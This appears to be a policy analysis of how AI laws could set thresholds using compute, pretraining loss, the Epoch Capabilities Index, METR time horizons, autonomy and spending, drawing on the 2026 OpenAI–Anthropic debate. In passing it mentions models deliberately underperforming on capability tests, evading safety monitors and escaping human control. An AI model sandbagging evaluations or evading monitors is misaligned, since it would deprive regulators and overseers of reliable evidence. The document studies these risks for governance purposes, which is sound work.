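"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a formula that predicts a model's final training loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.94. OpenAI reported that it predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A better training method lowers the loss without changing the FLOP count.

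The losses that different developers report are not comparable, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 500 for both. If one developer's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4. If the other's splits it into 200, the loss is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, and both models have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte.

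The result also depends on the test text. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, and developers test on different mixtures, so their results are not directly comparable. A model may also have memorised the test text in training. A regulator could solve both problems by keeping a secret reference text and requiring every developer to report bits per byte on it.

A model's loss is an average over all the text it is tested on. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus would make up a tiny part of any general collection of text, so a model could get much better at predicting them while its overall loss barely changed. Later training can also make a model far more useful without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

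### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores are closer to what the law cares about, but a single benchmark has a short life. Weak models score near zero on it, and within a few years strong ones score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which rests on one equation:

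score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its tasks are about equally hard. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

The equation allows comparisons between models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it a capability of 1. Model B takes only the hard one and also scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The hard benchmark's difficulty must be estimated from models that took both. For example, a model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 2, and if it scores 27% on the hard one, the hard one's difficulty must be 3.

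A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both using an easy benchmark, WinoGrande. The published ECI uses a different scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) matches other indices to it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

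Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on that scale of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also calculates the index for separate fields, and on software engineering Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. A law aimed at automated hacking, with a threshold of 165 on the general index, would therefore cover Astra but miss Fable 5.1, the better model at software. Drafters worried about a particular danger should use an index for the relevant field if one exists.

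A developer can run the benchmarks on saved copies of a model during training, but not before training starts. Fitting the equation takes seconds, so the main expense is running the tests. Many of the scores come from outside sources that gave different models different tools and instructions, so the index is less objective than it looks as a single number.

A model's ECI score can also change even if the model doesn't, because every new result goes into the same calculation. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models had yet done well on them. As better models take those tests, the difficulty estimates will shift, and so will the capability estimates for older models. A statute that uses the ECI should name a fixed version and its list of benchmarks. Otherwise, a competitor's results could put a developer over the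 threshold.

### Time horizon

An ECI of 166 means little to a legislator. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead reports a model's time horizon in hours. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is not how long the model can run unattended, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

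METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages their successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that it used until this spring, it had no valid human time and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

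ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, a reflects the model's general ability, and b is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for any success rate q, one solves for t:

log2(t) = (a − ln(q/(1 − q)))/b

At 50% the inner logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). With t in minutes, a model with a = 5.94 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. At 80% the inner logarithm is 1.39, and its horizon is 3.2 hours.

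The right success rate for a legal threshold depends on the danger. An attacker can often try again after a failure, so a 50% success rate may be more than enough. A company deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised would want 80% or better. METR does not report a 99% horizon, and measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short.

Another fault of the 80% horizon is that it can fall when a model gets better at tasks it mostly fails, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers per model, so it can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately. A developer could thus bring its model below a legal threshold by improving it.

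Time horizons have grown quickly, and the estimates have become less certain. The 50% time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A threshold of 24 hours would lie inside both intervals.

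The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. On 20 November it published results from a set of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

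Uncertainty about human completion times matters more for a law than for a chart of progress, because a legal threshold depends on the time horizon itself, which is less reliable than its doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the earlier results with different assumptions about human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than average, and rose by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were counted.

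The choice of tasks also introduces error, which METR (2026) estimates is often a factor of two in either direction. When METR changed its task suite in January, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" (METR, 2026), so a statute has to name the suite as well as the number of hours. The same tenfold increase in task length can also require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

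METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design an evaluation that its own staff could use, none of the designs was good enough. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data, and argues that the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times too high. His comparison uses those extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, but a legislator still should not read "one week" as a week of ordinary office work.

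Of the quantities considered here, time horizon takes the most work to measure properly. METR needs one to two weeks per measurement, and spends much of that time finding the right tools for the model and checking for cheating.

### Autonomy

Time horizon is the best available measure of what a model could do alone. It does not depend on what people allow the model to do, so those permissions need a separate measure.

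Most published schemes for measuring autonomy use levels. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, at level 3 the driver must take over when the car asks, and at level 4 the car can stop safely by itself if nobody responds. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a similar scale for AI in 2023, running from a tool under full human control to an independent agent.

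*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The system asks an approver for consent before risky steps, while an observer can only watch and press a stop button. The paper treats the level as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. This approach suits a statute because an inspector can check a system's settings to see whether it must wait for approval.

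Autonomy levels are coarse, and one system may operate at several. An agent might book meetings without approval but need approval for every payment. Mairittha and colleagues (December 2025) offer a continuous alternative, the share of decisions a system makes without a human. If it makes 990 out of 1,000 decisions alone, its autonomy is 99%.

The share depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Suppose those 1,000 decisions are payments, and a human approves the ten largest, which make up 90% of the money. The system is 99% autonomous by number and 10% autonomous by value. A developer could also lower the share by adding trivial questions for a human to answer. If one employee approves 400 actions an hour, with nine seconds for each, the system would count as barely autonomous even though nobody is really in control. A statute that uses the share should weight decisions by their consequences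 and require that the human have the time and information to refuse.

Both measures can be taken only after someone deploys the system. They suit duties on operators, such as keeping a human in charge of a power grid, but can't be used to decide whether a developer may train a model.

The composite measure CASX combines capability, autonomy, scale and access. The idea is sound, since danger depends on more than capability, but the details are hard to define. For example, "access" could mean the systems the AI can reach or the people who can reach the AI, and a statute would have to specify which.

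It would also have to say how the four parts combine. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. A model sealed in a laboratory scores 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for each of the other three, while another system scores 0.3 on all four. Both average 0.3, but multiplying the parts gives the second system a score nine times as high. Neither method is obviously right, and a developer could challenge either in court. Writing the parts as separate conditions would be simpler, for example a time horizon above a stated length together with permission to act without approval. Each condition would then need its own evidence, and a judge could see which ones the system had met.

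### Spending and users

A law can apply to companies above a certain size instead of measuring their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on a developer's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. The law would then cover everything such a company did, including its work on unreleased models and the security of its research secrets. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

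Spending remains a useful measure when a developer moves its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning or inference, a shift that undermines a FLOP count. The figure is available every year, whether or not a new model is in training, and accountants already know how to audit it. A spending threshold also exempts universities and small firms, although a compute threshold does too, since spending and compute rise together.

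A company's spending or revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its AI is. A large company may spend billions on AI for advertising, while a small one fine-tunes a powerful free model for a few thousand dollars. Companies can also divide spending among subsidiaries or move it to a partner, so the law has to count affiliated firms together. California's SB 53 uses a company measure alongside compute. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

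The number of users measures how many people a failure could reach. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to find the most widely used models, but they note that nobody knows it before release. The EU's figure of 10,000 registered business users can also understate a model's reach, because one of those businesses may put the model in an app with ten million customers. A model that anyone can download may have no reliable user count.

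### How the quantities compare

No quantity is both measurable early and closely tied to the harm, so a drafter will usually need more than one. A law can use compute or spending to determine who must report before training, and a capability test, preferably in the field of the feared harm, to determine which models need stronger safeguards. It can then base an operator's duties on how much autonomy the operator grants the model.

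The scores below are rough judgements from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, so a 5 for cost means the quantity is cheap to measure. The objectivity scores assume a statute that defines its terms carefully.

| Quantity | First known | Earliness | Objectivity | Cost | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Pretraining loss, on a common text | During training, with forecasts before | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
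| ECI, fixed version | Late in training or after it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time horizon | Late in training or after it | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Level of autonomy granted | At deployment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of decisions without a human | In use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CASX | In use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Developer's annual spending | Every year, before any particular model | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Number of users | In use | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

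## Testing whether the index tracks the dangerous capabilities

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 165 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The legislators who voted for it were worried that an AI system might break into a power grid, help someone make a pathogen, or do AI research faster than people can supervise it. The law works only if the models that can do these things, and no others, score 165 or more.

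That can go wrong in four ways:

- The index may leave out a source of capability. A measure of pretraining, for example, misses what a model learns afterwards.
- An average may hide a peak, as when a model is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else.
- Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. Going from 160 to 165 could matter much more than going from 155 to 160.
- Developers may change the number without changing the ability, once the law gives them a reason to.

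Most of these problems came up in November and December 2026, when senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about using pretraining loss to limit AI development.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity, which expresses the same quantity as loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, and that later methods mostly put it to use. If so, a fall in loss can reveal a general advance before anyone has thought of the right test for the model's new abilities.

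Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, which AI companies rarely disclose. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reduced the loss to below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

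He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They would then set the next limit. OpenAI staff told critics that this was not yet a specific proposal.

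Pachocki himself listed four difficulties. Different developers' losses are hard to compare. A loss figure is only distantly related to the evaluations that developers can act on. It misses advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. If it is 0.65, going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes two-fifths of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.40, the same step removes only a fifteenth.

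### Whether progress sped up in 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, all tested on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

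The ratio of seven is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Oddly, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching change. If a law had required an emergency review whenever progress doubled in speed, the loss figures would have triggered one in 2026, but the ECI would not have.

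Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Benchmark scores reflect both abilities but the loss reflects only prediction, so a model can do better on benchmarks with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance comes from each ability.

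gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation for the steep fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's losses fit this fairly well. They seem to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's were nearly flat.

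The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on little text and may not have corrected for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis, by itself, for a limit. His main objection is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

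| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. That gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's public scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

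GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. If a law had banned models with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss has at least a certain level of capability, but that a model with a high loss may have it too. A legal limit on loss would therefore miss dangerous models more often than it caught harmless ones.

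Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that the laws then in preparation relied largely on the assumption that capability gains would come from more pretraining.

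Kaplan's comparison shows that loss and the index disagree, but not that the index tracks danger. Many benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can check, and developers use the same kind of question in reinforcement learning. Some of o3's lead over GPT-4.5 may therefore come from practice at the kind of task the index measures. Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

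The scores also depend on who calculates the index. Epoch's public version scores o1 at 142.67, almost the same as Anthropic's version, but it scores o3 at 147.06 (90% confidence interval 145.34 to 148.51). A law with a threshold of 148 would cover o3 if the regulator used Anthropic's version, but not if it used Epoch's.

Kaplan's article also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is a problem for laws that rely on training compute. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below it.

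### How much a loss limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and that loss.

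At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without improvement in pretraining. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code. That partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI used only code, which newer models have been trained on more.

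If the same rate held for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. After three years under the limit, the best models would have gained about 21 points, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov isn't sure that his result carries over to the leading companies, especially if a limit forced them to rely on later training. They would then have more reason to invest in it, and the gain at a fixed loss could well exceed 6.9 points a year.

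### What each side would do instead

Pachocki's and Kaplan's proposals are closer than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements", and Kaplan would start from those. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to track an index of capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For models that the public can't use, outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

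Two of Kaplan's measures track a dangerous capability much more closely than any general index does. He wants above all to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human oversight, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research is directly relevant to that risk. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki has proposed a number for that share that a legislator could adopt.

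The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports a loss limit but prefers other ways of slowing AI down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it would be easy to make losses comparable across companies, because a third party could test every company's models on a shared set of texts. They worry more that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

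Larsen and his co-authors also expect an overhang, a stock of improvements that a company has discovered but is not yet allowed to use. A company held at a loss of 0.70 could keep inventing better training methods, then catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit rose. Anyone who stole the methods could use them sooner. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore limit research on training methods as well, and they want a reasonable third party to adjudicate. Pachocki's article doesn't assign that role to anyone.

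### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but the same can happen to any measure used in a law. Loss and capability were correlated in the past partly because developers had no reason to separate them.

A developer could deliberately make the index diverge from a model's capabilities. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing Z that occur in the text. An auditor would notice the infinite perplexity immediately.

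A subtler version might go undetected. Suppose that 1% of the words in the test text contain a Z, and that the developer cuts the probability the model gives each of them by a factor of 1,000. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07. That would raise a model's loss from 0.69, in the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, back to 0.76, and users would hardly notice.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training a copy of the model to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Some cases would still be hard to decide. For example, a company might switch from training its models to predict one token at a time to training them to predict several at once, which could raise the measured loss. Because there can be good engineering reasons for this change, an auditor could not easily show that the company had made it to evade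 the law.

Davidmanheim thinks loss may still be harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter in the same exchange, thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities people care about. Both think a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

The ECI would face a different version of the problem. Developers have so far wanted high benchmark scores because they attract customers, but if a score of 165 triggered costly duties, developers would have a reason to prefer 164. French labour law similarly puts extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

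A cluster of models just below a threshold may mean that developers are keeping their models weaker, in which case the law is working. The scores could also be misleadingly low, either because developers removed unrelated skills while leaving the dangerous ability intact or because the models deliberately underperformed in the test. To tell the difference, a regulator has to test the dangerous ability itself.

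A limit can also make AI more dangerous even if companies fully comply with it. Kaplan expects that a cap on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe.

### A peak in one domain

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

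At 14 points a year, the leading ECI score rises by about 8 points in seven months. If hacking normally improves in step with general ability, a model like this could score 157 on the index and exploit software flaws as well as a typical model at 165, so a law with a threshold of 165 would not cover it.

An index for cybersecurity alone would do better, but it would still average the skills of finding flaws and exploiting them. A model that scored 8 points higher than expected at exploiting flaws, but only as expected at finding them, would come out 4 points ahead. An attacker may need a model only to exploit flaws, since lists of known but unrepaired flaws are easy to get. The drafter should therefore describe the feared act as narrowly as a test can measure it, for example "gains control of a fully updated server without human help".

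Some specialised systems would have no ECI score. A model trained on DNA sequences can't answer general-knowledge questions or write software, so most of the benchmarks don't apply to it. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### Three ways to combine domain scores

A law that relies on tests in several domains must specify how to combine the results. In this example, three hypothetical models take tests in hacking, biology and AI research. Each test is scored out of 100, and the threshold is 60.

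| Model | Hacking | Biology | AI research | Average | Average of 60 or more | 60 or more in any domain | 60 or more in all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 35 | 40 | 55 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| B | 85 | 80 | 30 | 65 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| C | 62 | 64 | 63 | 63 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Model A is the best of the three at hacking, and only the any-domain rule covers it. The all-domains rule covers only model C, which is the weakest at hacking and is not outstanding at anything.

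An average lets a low score in one field offset a dangerously high score in another. Model B's developer could get below the threshold by cutting the model's biology score from 80 to 64, which lowers the average to 59.7, without reducing the model's hacking ability. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but a developer could lower it in the same way.

The any-domain rule suits most dangers that legislators worry about, because one dangerous capability is enough to cause a disaster. It also produces more false alarms as the number of tests grows. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding the threshold in each of ten domains, and the errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of exceeding at least one. Regulators can address this by repeating only the tests in which a model appears to exceed the threshold, which costs much less than repeating all ten.

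An all-domains rule makes sense only when the harm requires several abilities together. A system that escaped human control might need to break into computers, obtain money and conceal its activity, and it might fail if it could not do all three. But when tests are imperfect, the rule often misses models that have every ability. If a model has ten abilities and each is tested independently with a 90% chance of detection, the tests will detect all ten only 35% of the time. The rule also misses a model that lacks one ability, even though a human accomplice may easily supply it.

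The threshold can differ by domain. A legislator who considers a pandemic worse than a wave of computer crime could set it at 50 for biology and 70 for hacking. An average with unequal weights would reflect the same preference less clearly, and it would still let a low score in one domain offset a high score in another.

### When a five-point rise means different things

The ECI has no physical unit like a degree of temperature, so equal increases in the index may not be equal increases in capability. The spacing between ECI scores depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to convert benchmark scores into capability estimates, and another curve could fit the benchmark scores about equally well but give different spacing.

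If three models score 50%, 73% and 98% on the same benchmark, the gap between the second and third is about three times the gap between the first and second on Epoch's type of curve. It is about 2.4 times on a curve derived from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Both curves rank the models in the same order.

Time horizons have a similar fault. Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase is much easier for AI at some task lengths than at others. The choice of measure also affects how much progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI finds that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on the ECI but by 40% on METR's time horizon. In a comparison of four measures, it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

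This matters little to a law that applies at a fixed score, because such a law needs only the order of the models. But a law that limits the rate of increase, such as "no more than five points a year", assumes that five points always represent the same added danger, and nobody has shown that they do. In a related complaint about Pachocki's scale, quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

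### The case for a single index

The best argument for a single index is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal components analysis to the benchmark scores of dozens of openly available models. One general dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%.

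If that holds for dangerous abilities, a regulator can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability from tests of its mathematics. The regulator would also have some protection against dangers it has not yet thought of, which is Pachocki's main reason for wanting a general measure. Domain tests can't offer that protection, because someone has to imagine a danger before writing a test for it. A broad index is also harder to manipulate than one benchmark.

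The number of dimensions is not settled, however. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a second dimension on which Anthropic's models stood out, as they were good at long tasks but worse at mathematics and vision. Scores may also rise together because developers work on many skills at once, even if those skills are largely unrelated. A developer that worked on only one skill would then break the pattern.

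High correlations can also mislead because they come from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Suppose a model's hacking score equals its general ability plus an independent deviation, typically of 5 points. If general ability typically varies by 20 points across all models, its correlation with the hacking score is 0.97. If it typically varies by only 3 points among the leading models, the correlation among them is 0.51.

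A legal threshold usually has to distinguish between the leading models, where the index is least informative. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 switched places on software engineering. Ivanov's equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but across models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so it may also be less informative about differences between the leading models.

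A regulator should therefore check the index on models close to the proposed threshold. It would test each model directly for the dangerous ability, then count how many models with that ability score below the threshold. If six models can carry out a serious cyberattack and two of them score below the threshold, the index misses a third of the dangerous models. The regulator could lower the threshold until it covers all six, then count how many harmless models this adds.

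With only six models, however, the true miss rate could be nearly 40% at 95% confidence, even if the index missed none of them. The regulator should also repeat the check whenever developers adopt a new training method, since reinforcement learning took only about two years to change what a given loss indicated about a model's capabilities.

### Screening, pacing and final findings

An index is good enough for screening, where the law uses the score only to decide which models a regulator examines more closely. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on extra tests. To miss fewer dangerous models, the law should set the threshold well below the level at which the danger is likely to appear. It should also let the regulator examine a low-scoring model if there is evidence that the model is unusually capable in one domain. A precedent for this is the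 EU's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

Pacing, meaning a limit on how fast or how far developers may advance, relies much more heavily on the index. With billions of dollars at stake, a developer would have a strong reason to shift its efforts to whatever the index omits. If legislators want such a limit, they should apply it when a model reaches either a stated loss or a stated capability score. For example, a loss threshold of 0.89 and a score threshold of 140 would have covered GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores, but not GPT-4o. The rule would still need an independent auditor, and it would not prevent an overhang.

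No index is good enough to settle whether a particular model is safe or too dangerous to use. A developer facing a ban should be able to see evidence that its model can do what the law is meant to prevent, and a score of 166 is not such evidence. A developer also should not be able to defend a model that can take down a power grid by citing a score of 164.

A middle course is to let the index create a rebuttable presumption, as training compute does in the EU. A high score would trigger temporary restrictions, which the developer could have lifted by passing tests in each domain the law names. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the best access to the model, but the tests must be good enough that passing them is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities.

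## Setting the level

Once drafters have chosen what to measure, they need to set a threshold. They can decide how much risk is tolerable and work out what level of capability would exceed it, or they can describe something that no AI system should be able to do without safeguards and test for that.

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compared the two methods. They considered a limit on risk more principled because it defines how much harm is too much, but harder to apply because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They advised developers to decide first how much risk is tolerable, use that to help choose a capability threshold, and rely mainly on that threshold when making decisions.

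### From a tolerable risk to a capability test

Suppose legislators fear that someone with no scientific training will use a model's advice to make and release a pathogen. The expected harm is

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × deaths per successful attack

The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | Guess |
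| Serious attempts | One every two years | Guess, from very few past cases |
| Chance of success that the model adds | 4 percentage points | Guess, until someone runs a trial |
| Expected extra deaths | 0.5 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 200 a year | Arithmetic |
| Tolerable limit | 100 a year | Political choice |
| Largest tolerable addition to the chance of success | 100 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 2 percentage points | Arithmetic |
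| Attackers who finish the laboratory work and then succeed | One in five | Guess |
| Largest tolerable addition to success in the laboratory | 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points | Arithmetic |

A regulator can test the last line by giving one group of untrained volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then asking both to complete a harmless laboratory task as hard as the real one. If 5% of the internet group and 18% of the model group succeed, the difference is 13 percentage points and the model is over the threshold.

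The result depends heavily on the guesses. With five attempts a year instead of one every two years, the tolerable difference falls from 10 points to 1, and a trial would need thousands of volunteers to detect it. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the tolerable difference would be 100 points, and no model could exceed it. Experts could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about either guess, so this method can't produce a precise threshold. Legislators can still use it to see which guess matters most, and to separate the one decision they should make themselves, the tolerable limit, from the estimates they should get from experts.

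### Starting from a capability

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) defines a "tripwire" as a capability that a model must not have unless its developer has put certain safeguards in place. His six candidates include guiding a non-expert through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, finding valuable new software flaws much faster, and automating AI research.

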